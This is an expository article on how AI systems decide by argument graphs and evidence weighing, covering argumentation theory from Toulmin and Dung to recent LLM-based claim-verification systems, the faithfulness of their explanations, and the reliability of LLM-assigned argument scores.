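# Decisions by argument and evidence in AI systems, and whether the reasons they give explain them

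## What it means for an AI system to decide by argument

An AI system that decides by argument states a claim, collects reasons for and against it, judges how strong each reason is, and applies a fixed rule to reach a verdict. The methods for doing this come from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents disputes as mathematical structures a program can evaluate. Researchers have used them to recommend films, to classify the outcomes of legislation, and more recently to check factual claims with the help of language models. Much of their appeal is that they leave a record a person can read and dispute.

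A neural network, by contrast, is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The finished network responds to a new input according to regularities that training has fixed in the weights, which is why people often call the process "pattern-matching". The network is opaque in the sense that an engineer can print out every weight but cannot see from the printout which considerations settled the answer, since no single weight corresponds to a consideration such as "the patient is allergic to this drug".

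A language model is a network of this kind whose input is text and whose output is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. When someone asks it whether a claim is true, it builds the answer one fragment at a time from those probabilities. The label "pattern-matching" describes this process but implies no limit on how good the answer can be. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes the internal reasoning of language models as "approximate and largely opaque", which makes their outputs hard to verify.

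Many models also write a chain of thought, a free-text reasoning trace that precedes the answer and can look just like a list of reasons. The same mechanism generates the steps and the conclusion. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues point out in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) that nothing in that mechanism guarantees that the conclusion follows from the steps. A reader who corrects a step cannot be sure that the answer will change accordingly.

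### The parts of an argument graph

The claim is the statement the system has to accept or reject. An argument is a reason offered for or against the claim, or for or against another argument. Evidence is the material an argument relies on, such as a trial result or a passage in a document. An argument either strengthens its target, which is called support, or weakens it, which is called attack.

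Vasileiou and colleagues give a medical example in which the claim is that a doctor should prescribe medication X. One supporting argument is that the patient's symptoms match condition Y, and another is that X treats Y effectively. A physician then adds that the patient has a contraindication, which attacks the argument about effectiveness. The case can be drawn as an argument graph, which the literature calls an argumentation framework. The graph has a point for the claim and for each of the three arguments, two support arrows into the claim, and one attack arrow into the argument about effectiveness. One could object that the contraindication bears on the claim itself, because it doesn't change how effective the drug is. A person or program has to choose where each arrow points, and that choice can change the result.

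Many systems give each claim and argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before other arguments affect it. Suppose the argument about effectiveness has a base score of 0.9 and the contraindication 0.8. The weighing rule, known in the literature as a semantics, starts with the outermost arguments and moves inward. Nothing attacks or supports the contraindication, so it keeps its 0.8. It lowers the score of the argument about effectiveness below 0.9, so that argument supports the claim less strongly. The claim's resulting score is its final strength, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns that score into a verdict. The formulas differ between weighing rules, but each rule is deterministic, so the same graph with the same scores always gives the same verdict and anyone can recompute the effect of a change. The argument trace is the record of the graph, its scores and the verdict.

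### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc explanations

Whether such a trace explains a decision depends on what one asks of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which report what actually determined the decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Its example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written justifications and writes one for each decision. The text tends to read well because it imitates text that reads well, but nothing ties it to the computation that produced the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that an explanation can convince people even when the decision is wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the worry to language models, arguing that their training favours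 plausible explanations over faithful ones. It gives the case of a doctor who accepts a model's explanation without checking it and treats the patient wrongly.

The extra component in that example produces a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the decision by a process that did not make it. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of argument-based explanation, contrasts this with intrinsic explanation, where the system itself decides by argument. One film recommender in the survey has an argument for suggesting *Hulk* to a user called Ana and an argument against it. The argument against defeats the argument for, so the system does not recommend the film, and this defeat both causes and explains the decision.

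A post-hoc explanation can still be faithful, and the survey describes some that represent the original system completely. For example, PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by the links between them, can be translated exactly into an argument graph. Each point in the graph is a page, and the arrows show which links raise or lower a page's score. The graph fully accounts for the scores, even though PageRank wasn't designed to work by argument. For neural networks, the survey lists only approximate translations, which leave out part of the computation.

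### From Toulmin's layout to argument graphs

People have long listed reasons in order to weigh them. In a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin recommended dividing a sheet of paper into two columns, for the reasons for and against a hard decision, because, he wrote, people seldom have them all in mind at the same time.

Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) examines what goes into an entry in such a column. Logicians since Aristotle had customarily set out arguments as two premises and a conclusion. Toulmin, a philosopher, thought this too simple and took the law courts as a better model, because lawyers distinguish between testimony, the interpretation of a statute, and a plea for exemption. In the book's best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject. If a challenger asks what supports the claim, the speaker gives the data, which is that Harry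 was born in Bermuda. If the challenger then asks how this supports the claim, the speaker needs a warrant rather than more facts. A warrant is a general rule that licenses the step from data to claim, in this case that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.

*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) uses the same example to explain the layout's three remaining elements. The backing is what makes the warrant hold, here the nationality statutes. A qualifier such as "presumably" states how firmly the conclusion follows. The rebuttal gives the exceptions, here that Harry's parents may have been aliens or that he may have become an American.

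Toulmin's layout lets a critic say exactly what is wrong with an argument. Someone may accept the claim about where Harry was born and still dispute the rule. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns the layout, which is still in use, into a graph that people and a language model edit together. The model's proposals take effect only once a person accepts them. Four professionals who tried the system distinguished the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from its standing, which for them depended on such things as authority and recency. Toulmin's layout captures role well but has little besides words like "presumably" to measure standing, which later methods measure with base scores.

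The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung took almost the opposite approach to Toulmin's and ignored what is inside an argument. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung 1995) treats each argument as an abstract point and defines a framework as a set of arguments together with a list of which attacks which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if that set attacks each of the argument's attackers.

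In Dung's opening example, two people from countries at war argue over whose government is blocking negotiations. The first says that the other's government refuses to recognise the speaker's own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, and neither side can claim victory. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. This attacks the reply, and no argument attacks it, so the first speaker's two arguments are accepted and the reply is rejected. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The calculation doesn't test whether the accusation of terrorism is true. It accepts the accusation because no argument in the graph attacks it, and the result is just as definite when a good reply is missing from the graph.

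Attacks alone also leave many disputes unresolved. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper, gives an example in which guidelines favour one drug and a recent trial favours another. Some experts consider the trial's evidence sufficient and others don't. Every argument here has at least one attacker, so the most cautious of Dung's rules accepts none of them. A more permissive rule allows three rival sets of arguments, two favouring the first drug and one favouring the second. Neither result is much help to a doctor who has to prescribe something. Later researchers added a support relation to the graphs, and then numerical strengths, which allow a weighing rule to favour one side.

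Dung's theory is about which arguments to accept, and choosing what to do takes a further step. Toni (2017), in *Explaining rational decision making by arguing*, dates work on that step from the early 1990s, naming Fox, Krause and Ambler. Part of the motive was dissatisfaction with decision theory. Amgoud and Prade (2006), in *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation*, complained that the usual approach puts the whole decision into one formula for ranking the options, so a user cannot see why one option beats another. In *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009), they presented what they called the first general argument-based framework for decisions. It first builds arguments about the facts and the options, and works out which are acceptable. It then compares the options in pairs by a stated principle, which may count only the arguments in favour,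 only those against, or both. The paper also observes that people use arguments in everyday decisions both to choose and to justify a choice already made. An argument trace can serve either purpose, and a reader cannot tell which from its form alone.

### Dividing the work between a language model and a rule

For a long time, people had to supply these systems with arguments, usually through a knowledge base or hand-written domain rules. Vasileiou and colleagues count this among the main reasons why practical use stayed limited. Language models changed that because they can write arguments on almost any subject. In Freedman and colleagues' (2024) system, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score, and a fixed rule then weighs the arguments to reach a decision.

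One illustration uses the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. Answering directly and answering after a reasoning trace both gave "false". In the argument-based version, the language model Mixtral supplied one supporting argument, that Kepler's works were once controversial, with a score of 0.85, and one attacking argument, about the lack of precise historical records, with a score of 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, above the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict was "true". The final score also depends on the claim's base score, which the illustration omits. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the rule used in the system's main experiments would give only 0.575. The supporting argument's score of 0.85 also looks too high, since the works having once been controversial is weak evidence that Spain banned them. A reader can see this at once and lower the score, which is the kind of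 correction the design is meant to allow.

Freedman and colleagues compare such a graph to a decision tree, a model made of explicit if-then rules that are necessarily a faithful account of what it does. The comparison holds for the step from scores to verdict but not for the scores themselves, because the reason Mixtral produced 0.85 and not 0.6 is as hidden as the reason for any other output of a network. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that fixes the claim's base score at 0.5, adds "uncertain" as a third verdict, and trains the language model to write and score arguments so that the rule's verdicts match known answers. With this training, a score becomes whatever number helps the rule reach the right answer. That number need not match anyone's estimate of the argument's merit, although the training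 can include penalties for scoring paraphrases of one argument differently. *MArgE* (2025) keeps the division of labour but draws the arguments from several language models.

Other designs divide the work between model and rule differently. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) break existing methods into four stages and examine what carries out each one. The table compares the 2024 system with Qlt-Arg, their own method for checking claims against retrieved documents.

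| Stage | Freedman and colleagues (2024) | Qlt-Arg, by Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Building the graph | A language model writes arguments for and against the claim | Each retrieved item is an argument; a model labels which items contradict each other |
| Assessing the arguments | The language model gives base scores | A model scores credibility, and the more credible of two conflicting items attacks the other |
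| Applying the weighing rule | The rule computes the claim's final strength | The rule marks which items are acceptable |
| Deciding | A threshold of 0.5 gives the verdict | A language model reads all the items, scores and marks, and answers |

The last row matters most for explanation. In Qlt-Arg, the weighing rule only annotates the evidence, and the language model can disregard those annotations when it gives the final answer. The trace therefore cannot show how much the graph influenced that answer. In the 2024 system, by contrast, the verdict must follow from the graph.

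We can therefore ask whether a system of this kind decides well and whether its record explains its decisions, and answering one question does not answer the other. On the first, Han and colleagues found that existing methods, run with recent language models, did not consistently improve performance. The second arises because anyone can inspect the decision rule, but the arguments and scores come from an opaque network.

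## Stating the claim and gathering arguments for and against it

The first step is to turn the question into a claim, because arguments support or attack statements, not questions. In an invented case, a doctor is considering drug X for a patient who has the condition it treats and also has kidney disease. The question "Should this patient take drug X?" becomes the claim "drug X will do this patient more good than harm". A randomised trial found that patients who took drug X did better than patients who took a placebo, which supports the claim. The patient's damaged kidneys may clear the drug too slowly and let it build up to a harmful level, which attacks the claim. The doctor has also read a newspaper report of the trial, but it isn't a separate reason to prescribe the drug, because everything in it comes from the trial.

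### From a question to a claim

The system that Freedman and colleagues described in 2024 accepts only claims that are either true or false. To test it, the researchers took questions and answers from existing collections. Language models performed poorly when judging a question and answer together, so the researchers had language models rewrite each pair as a single statement and then corrected the statements by hand. A claim can stand alone or come with background information, such as a patient's history. The system assumes this information is true, so an error in it would affect the arguments without being debated itself.

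Doctors seldom face a yes-or-no question. Here the options might include drug X, a lower dose of it, drug Y and no drug. Freedman and colleagues note that a system could list candidate answers and run the procedure on each, which helps only if the best option is on the list. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) takes the list from clinical guidelines instead.

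A system can also test rival claims against the same evidence. In GroundWork, the argument editor built by Vink and colleagues, a language model marks each piece of evidence as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim, and the program lists first the evidence that best separates the claims. In one scenario, an analyst compares the claim that the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years with the claim that it cannot. Much of the evidence, such as the country's reliance on China, describes circumstances that both claims share. An analyst who had stated only the second claim could easily have counted all of it as support. Likewise, the seriousness of the patient's condition in the drug X case is a reason for treatment, but it favours drug Y as much as drug X.

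"More good than harm" also combines a factual judgement with a value judgement. Trials can estimate how many hospital stays the drug prevents and how often it damages kidneys. No trial can show how many prevented hospital stays make up for one case of kidney failure, because that depends on what the patient cares about, so two doctors could agree on every number and still disagree about the claim. Freedman and colleagues (2026) kept opinions out of one set of test claims, partly by dropping any claim that contained the word "should". The drug X claim would pass that filter despite its value judgement. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that people set the goals and values while the system works out how the evidence bears on them.

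Mixing facts and values can distort a graph. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) extracts graphs from debates and uses a dispute over a carbon tax as its running example. The Greens argue that the tax reduces emissions, and this argument has a base score of 0.7. Their argument that the revenue could go into renewable energy supports it, and the conservatives' argument that the tax raises costs for households and firms attacks it. Under the example's weighing rule, the emissions argument ends with a score of 0.71, compared with 0.82 without the attack. But higher costs are a reason not to introduce the tax, not evidence that it fails to reduce emissions. The parties disagree about whether the country should introduce the tax, and the graph has no node for that claim.

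### How the wording can fix the result

The wording of a claim determines which arguments are relevant to it. If the doctor's claim were "drug X works for this condition", the kidney disease would be irrelevant and the trial would support the claim with nothing against it. The fuller claim is still vague, because it doesn't specify a time period or what the drug is being compared with. One argument may compare the drug with no treatment and another with drug Y, but they will still appear in the graph as opposing arguments. Freedman and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in 2026 with real-world claims that were ambiguous about time, and had a language model write the date into each one.

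Even a precise claim can be worded in a way that favours one answer. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) point out in *FramingQA* that a yes-or-no question has no neutral version, because it has to name one of the options. They gave nine language models the same facts in many wordings. In one example, a person wants to sue a national chain after the local shop has closed. The model correctly answers yes when asked whether this is a question about courts, but wrongly answers yes again when asked whether it is a consumer question. They found that a model could have high average accuracy even when there were almost no cases it got right in every wording. A claim also names one option, so a model that writes arguments about it is open to the same influence.

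Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, measured the effect in medicine. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked matched questions, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". Another model then classified each answer by the direction of the evidence it reported. Answers to oppositely worded questions agreed in about 72.0% of pairs, compared with about 76.2% when a model was asked the same positive question twice. Opposite wording therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, while nearly a quarter of pairs disagreed even when the wording was identical. The effect grew when the user kept pressing the same view over several turns of conversation. The models answered directly, without building graphs, but a graph-building system uses the same kind of model to write and score its arguments.

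The problem is harder to detect in questions about values, because there is no correct answer to compare with. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) argues that an apparent difference in values can't be interpreted if an equivalent question format would reverse it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tests models on moral proposals and their negations, because logic determines how the two answers should relate, whereas a different answer to a looser paraphrase might reflect a real difference in meaning.

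Anyone can apply the negation test to an argument graph, and it reveals a bias in the threshold as well as in the model. Suppose the arguments for and against "drug X will do more good than harm" balance exactly, giving the claim a strength of 0.5. Freedman and colleagues' 2024 system calls a claim true only if its strength is above 0.5, so it would reject both this claim and its opposite. In *ArgRAG*, Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025) count 0.5 as true, so their system would accept both. Freedman and colleagues' 2026 system avoids the contradiction by answering "uncertain" for any strength between one third and two thirds.

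### Generating arguments with a language model

Once someone has fixed the claim, the 2024 system prompts a language model for one argument that supports it and one that attacks it. Together with the claim, these form a graph of three points, or nodes, which the researchers call depth one. For depth two, the system prompts the model for a supporter and an attacker of each of those two arguments, which adds four nodes for a total of seven. For drug X, the model might produce the following graph.

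| Node | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Drug X will do this patient more good than harm | |
| 1 | In a randomised trial, patients on drug X did better than patients on a placebo | Supports the claim |
| 2 | The patient's kidney disease may let the drug build up to a harmful level | Attacks the claim |
| 3 | The trial was large | Supports 1 |
| 4 | The trial excluded people with kidney disease | Attacks 1 |
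| 5 | The kidneys remove most of the drug from the body | Supports 2 |
| 6 | A lower dose would prevent the build-up | Attacks 2 |

A second prompt has the model rate the strength of each argument, and this rating becomes the argument's base score. The claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate, depending on the version of the system. The weighing rule first uses arguments 3 and 4 to adjust the strength of argument 1, and arguments 5 and 6 to adjust the strength of argument 2. It then uses arguments 1 and 2 to adjust the strength of the claim. Argument 6 favours the drug because it weakens argument 2, which attacks the claim.

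The model may produce a different graph each time, since it chooses its words partly at random. Freedman and colleagues also found that performance varied widely between three versions of each prompt, so they kept the versions with the best average. The graph is also limited because each argument has exactly one target. Argument 4 bears on both the trial and the kidney disease, since it means that the trial cannot show whether the drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease, but the graph can include only one of those links.

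### Where the arguments come from

In this design, the model draws its arguments from what it learned in training. The system therefore needs no documents, but it gives a doctor who doubts argument 1 no trial report to check.

ArgRAG, Zhu and colleagues' system, starts from documents instead. A search program retrieves the five or ten passages that best match the claim, and each passage becomes an argument. The claim and all the passages get a base score of 0.5. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and ArgRAG discards the irrelevant ones. The model then reads the remaining passages together and lists the pairs that support or contradict each other. ArgRAG draws arrows in both directions between each pair, so passages can strengthen or weaken one another as well as the claim.

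A reader can check every argument in such a graph against its passage, but the quality of the passages depends on the collection they come from. ArgRAG drew evidence from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for one of its two tests and from Reddit discussions for the other. Zhu and colleagues note that one passage can contain several arguments, even contradictory ones, while the graph treats it as a single point. If the model finds every passage irrelevant, the program asks it for an answer directly, which leaves no argument trace.

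Because ArgRAG gives passages equal scores and lets them support each other, the newspaper report can make the case for the drug look much stronger without giving the doctor any new information about it. Suppose ArgRAG retrieves only the trial and a passage on kidney disease, with no link between them. Both have a strength of 0.5, so their effects cancel out and the claim stays at 0.5. If ArgRAG also retrieves the newspaper report, and the model labels it as supporting both the claim and the trial, the trial and the report raise each other to about 0.65, and the claim rises to about 0.69.

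Using documents chosen by a person or an institution avoids some of the hazards of open search. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application that lets users upload PDFs they trust, which the model draws on when it writes its arguments. A hospital could supply its own treatment guideline, which experts have reviewed and which usually covers when a drug is unsuitable. But the guideline may be out of date, or may not cover a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses.

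Arguments can also come from people who have already debated the matter. Alfano and colleagues store the speaker, wording, date and topic with each argument they extract from a debate, so a reader can find, for example, which arguments about climate came from parties on the left. Arguments from a debate show what people actually believe and dispute, which a model writing from memory can only imitate. But a good argument that no participant thought of will be missing. If no one at a meeting about drug X knew of the kidney disease, the graph would show no objection to the drug.

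### Linking each argument to its source

Vasileiou and colleagues want every argument linked to the exact passage it came from, so that a reader can catch claims that the model invented or that the source doesn't support. GroundWork records what each argument derives from and whether it came from a document or someone added it later. It also keeps the arguments it extracted separate from the graph the user edits, so a user who thinks the program misread a passage can reject the argument without erasing the original extraction.

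In one of Vink and colleagues' scenarios, a researcher considers the claim that adding a redesigned cancer immunotherapy to an existing treatment improves patients' outcomes. GroundWork gathers sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against it. The researcher sorts them by source and finds that twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone. The step from mice to patients appears in none of the documents, so GroundWork marks it as inferred. The researcher then narrows the claim to mice, although a simple count of the evidence would have favoured the wider claim by four to one.

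A link to a source shows only that someone wrote the words. The newspaper quotation in Argument 1 could be accurate even if the newspaper had misreported the trial.

### Where this stage goes wrong

A model that writes from memory can invent a trial and describe it as fluently as a real one. The weighing rule uses only the scores, so an invented trial with a base score of 0.9 counts for more than a real one with a score of 0.6.

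The quota of one supporter and one attacker causes a different problem. Freedman and colleagues use the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. The argument for it is that milk is a traditional remedy, and the argument against it is that no studies confirm the effect. Neither gives a reader much information about coughs. When nearly all the evidence is on one side, the model still has to produce an argument for the other, and only a low base score can stop that argument from counting too much. When there are five good reasons against a drug, the quota leaves out four of them. ArgLLM-App allows up to four arguments per side but requires the same number on each. The 2026 system of Freedman and colleagues accepts any number of supporters and attackers, though it still doesn't tie them to retrieved documents.

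Missing options are harder to notice because every argument in the graph can be sound. If drug Y treats the condition as well as drug X and is safe for the kidneys, a system whose graph covers only drug X may correctly accept that drug X will do more good than harm, and the patient will still get the worse drug.

Errors also accumulate across steps. Vasileiou and colleagues cite work on the full process of preparing an argumentative essay, in which language models did well on the separate tasks but worse when the tasks followed one another. If a system has to find the evidence, write the argument, choose its target and score it, and has an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, it will get all four right about 66% of the time.

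### Checking the graph automatically

A common safeguard is to have a second language model review the graph. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), the reviewer sends warnings and suggestions back to the model that wrote the graph, until the reviewer accepts it or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The researchers behind CAF-Gen, Bąba and Chudziak, later tested the reliability of such a reviewer in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026).

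The researchers started with 112 short texts for which people had already drawn the argument graphs. They made 404 damaged copies of the graphs by removing a required field, giving two elements the same identifier, pointing a link to an element that didn't exist, or making arguments support each other in a circle. The reviewer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, checked every damaged and undamaged graph three times. It caught between 96% and 100% of each kind of damage in at least one of the three attempts. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical attempts for 6.2% of the correct graphs. An ordinary program that tests for the same defects made no errors and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with almost three seconds for the reviewer.

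The false alarms were more common in graphs with exceptions (13.8%) than in those without (5.6%). The reviewer sometimes treated a statement that blocks an argument as support for it, and then flagged the argument as self-defeating. Medical arguments contain many exceptions, such as "unless the patient has kidney disease". In a loop like CAF-Gen's, a false alarm sends a correct graph back for unnecessary changes.

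Bąba and Chudziak conclude that exact programs should check everything they can, language models should judge only what is left, and people should settle what the models cannot. The experiment supports the first part of that proposal well, although the graphs had only three to ten nodes and came from one collection. It did not measure how well a language model judges whether a graph matches its text, which is the task the proposal leaves to language models. An exact program also can't check anything its designers haven't specified. When the researchers had a model fill in the graphs, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of permitted values. The field for the type of reasoning an argument uses had no such list, and the model put invalid labels there in 24 of the 112 graphs. A permitted value can also be wrong, so a graph would still be well formed if the model labelled the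 patient's kidney disease as support for taking drug X.

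## Judging which evidence is relevant and how far to believe it

After gathering arguments, a system must decide how much each one should count. Most systems give each argument a single base score that has to reflect four judgements: whether the statement is true, whether it bears on the claim, how strongly it would count if true, and whether it adds anything to the evidence already counted. The table applies all four to the drug X case.

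| Evidence | Is it true? | Does it bear on the claim? | How strongly would it count if true? | Is it independent of what the doctor has counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial result | Very probably, if the doctor has read the trial report | Yes, in favour | Less than it first seems, because the trial excluded people with kidney disease | Yes |
| The risk that damaged kidneys let the drug build up | The diagnosis is certain, the build-up is not | Yes, against | It depends on the dose and on how badly damaged the kidneys are | Yes, it rests on the patient's own tests |
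| The newspaper report | Suppose it is accurate | Yes, in favour | As strongly as the trial, if the doctor had no other source | No, everything in it comes from the trial |

A single score doesn't show whether doubts about relevance or credibility lowered it. Suppose the trial gets 0.5 because it excluded patients like this one. An anonymous forum post about a kidney patient who collapsed after taking drug X also gets 0.5, because nobody can tell whether it happened. The weighing rule treats the two alike, but the doctor would want to follow up the trial with a study in kidney patients and the post with a check on its author.

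Independence is also a relation between pieces of evidence, but a base score is given to a single argument. Even a very good model cannot detect that the newspaper report repeats the trial if its only input is the report.

### Relevance as a change in probability

Under Rule 401 of the United States Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable than it would be without the evidence. This standard is deliberately low. Whether a witness is believable and how much weight the testimony deserves are separate questions, which the jury usually decides.

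Probability theory defines relevance in the same way. Evidence E is relevant to a claim C if P(C | E), the probability of C given E, differs from P(C), the probability of C before. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant to it if the ratio is 1.

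Suppose the doctor starts with even odds that drug X will do this patient more good than harm. A good trial result has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The second figure is high because the drug could do well in the trial and still harm a patient whom the trial would have excluded. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.67. If the trial had included people with kidney disease, the second figure might have been 0.1, which would give a ratio of 8 and a probability of 0.89. The exclusion makes the trial result weaker evidence about this patient, but no less true.

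The word "before" in the definition makes the newspaper report's relevance depend on what the doctor has already counted. The report is relevant to a doctor who has never heard of the trial. Once the doctor has counted the trial, the report is equally likely to appear whether or not the drug suits this patient, so its ratio is 1. Multiplying by 2 again would raise the probability to 0.8 with no new information. However, if a language model supplied the trial from memory and the doctor suspects that the model invented it, a newspaper report is good evidence that the trial took place. In the graph, the report should then support the argument about the trial and have no direct arrow to the claim.

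### Critical questions for an expert's opinion

People rarely have likelihood ratios available. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a more practical aid, the argument scheme, a common pattern of reasoning with critical questions for testing it. A scheme resembles one of Toulmin's warrants, and its questions prompt the reader to look for the exceptions that Toulmin called rebuttals.

Walton's best-known scheme is argument from expert opinion. If an expert in some field asserts a statement that belongs to that field, the statement is plausibly true. The conclusion stands until someone finds a bad answer to one of six questions. Suppose the newspaper also quotes a cardiologist who says drug X is safe for people with kidney disease.

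| Critical question | Applied to the cardiologist | Judgement it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person a credible expert? | Does the cardiologist treat patients with drug X? | Truth |
| Does the statement belong to the expert's field? | How kidneys clear a drug is closer to a kidney specialist's field | Truth |
| What exactly did the expert assert? | "Usually safe in mild kidney disease" would say much less about a patient with severe disease | Relevance and strength |
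| Is the expert trustworthy? | Does the manufacturer pay the cardiologist? | Truth |
| Do other experts agree? | A kidney specialists' guideline may advise against the drug | Truth |
| What evidence does the opinion rest on? | If it rests only on the trial, it adds no data, and the trial had no such patients | Independence and strength |

In an argument graph, each bad answer becomes an attack on the expert's statement. A reader can then see why the system discounted the cardiologist, which a score of 0.4 alone would not show. The questions don't determine how much each answer should lower the score, so someone still has to supply those numbers.

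A program must also identify an argument's scheme, because the scheme determines which questions it should ask. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) ran eleven language models on 46 tasks from earlier research on argumentation. Naming an argument's scheme was one of five tasks on reasoning. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.560 across those five tasks, where 1 means that it applied every label correctly.

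### Where base scores come from

Freedman and colleagues' 2024 system uses the simplest method, which is to ask a language model for a single number that combines all the judgements. Scoring several criteria separately keeps some of those judgements apart. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language models debate a question as experts while another coordinates them. The coordinating model scores every argument for relevance to the task, for the reasoning or evidence it offers, and for logical soundness. The argument's base score is the average of the three.

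Averaging the scores lets strength on one criterion make up for a fatal weakness on another. An argument that scores 0.1 for relevance and 0.9 on each of the other two criteria averages 0.63, although it has almost nothing to do with the question and should hardly count. Multiplying the scores would give 0.08. No criterion directly measures whether the statement is true, so a model could give high marks for evidence to a statement that cites an invented trial.

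A third method avoids absolute numbers. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had models choose the better of two arguments on the same topic, many times over, and turned the choices into strengths with the Bradley-Terry formula. If γᵢ and γⱼ are the strengths of arguments i and j, the probability that i wins the comparison is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

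An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times in four. People find it easier to choose between two arguments than to rate one, and the same may hold for models. But only the ratios between strengths matter, so the method ranks the arguments without showing whether the best one is any good. A designer who wants base scores from 0 to 1 has to set the scale another way.

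Finally, a designer can train a separate program on human ratings. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) simulates debaters whose position on a question changes according to an explicit formula. One version takes the strength of each argument from a language model. Another takes it from a classifier, a smaller network trained on crowd workers' ratings to give the text of each argument a single score.

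### How good the scores are

Jin and colleagues noticed that the models they used often gave scores of 0 or 1 when the argument did not warrant it, and frequently gave 0.8 or more regardless of quality. An extreme score can decide the outcome regardless of the other arguments, and when many scores are high, the weighing rule can barely distinguish between the arguments. Jin and colleagues therefore ruled out 0 and 1 and told the model to give an adequate argument 0.5 and to keep most scores between 0.30 and 0.70. This spreads the scores out but doesn't help a model tell which argument deserves the higher score.

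Yang and colleagues tested that ability on arguments that crowd workers had rated for quality. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified which side 94 of 97 arguments were on, but the strengths it assigned to the same 97 were almost useless as a guide to the crowd's ratings. Their correlation with those ratings was only 0.089, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The classifier's correlation was 0.720 over 100 arguments.

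The comparison favors the classifier, which Yang and colleagues had trained on data from the same family. The sample is also small enough that the model's true correlation could be nearly 0.3, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. Other studies found moderate agreement at best. The best of Ocampo and colleagues' twelve models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.493 for agreement with human choices, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its rankings correlated with the human rankings at 0.327 to 0.477, depending on the measure. The models were far more consistent than accurate, with at most 7.75% of their choices differing across three runs. Getting the same score from a repeated prompt is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

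Ajjour and colleagues concluded that judging the quality of arguments was the hardest of the five groups of skills they tested. GPT-4.1's best score on it was 0.477, compared with 0.664 on tasks such as telling which side an argument takes. Without worked examples in the prompt, moving to a larger model of the same family changed the quality score by between −0.025 and 0.062, less than for the other tasks of judging and analysing arguments. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, so they show that the difficulty persisted up to about GPT-4.1, but not how far later models have overcome it.

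Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four political experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. In two of the experiments, people had rated arguments for and against policies such as oil drilling and tax cuts. Among the models that answered often enough to compare, rank correlations with the human ratings ran from 0.225 to 0.523 in one experiment and from −0.079 to 0.18 in the other, where none could be distinguished from zero.

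The models' opinions also followed their own ratings less closely than people's did. The rank correlation between opinions and ratings was 0.788 and 0.904 for people in the two experiments. Every model scored lower than both figures, some of them much lower. This is one reason to prefer a fixed weighing rule, which has to use the ratings it receives.

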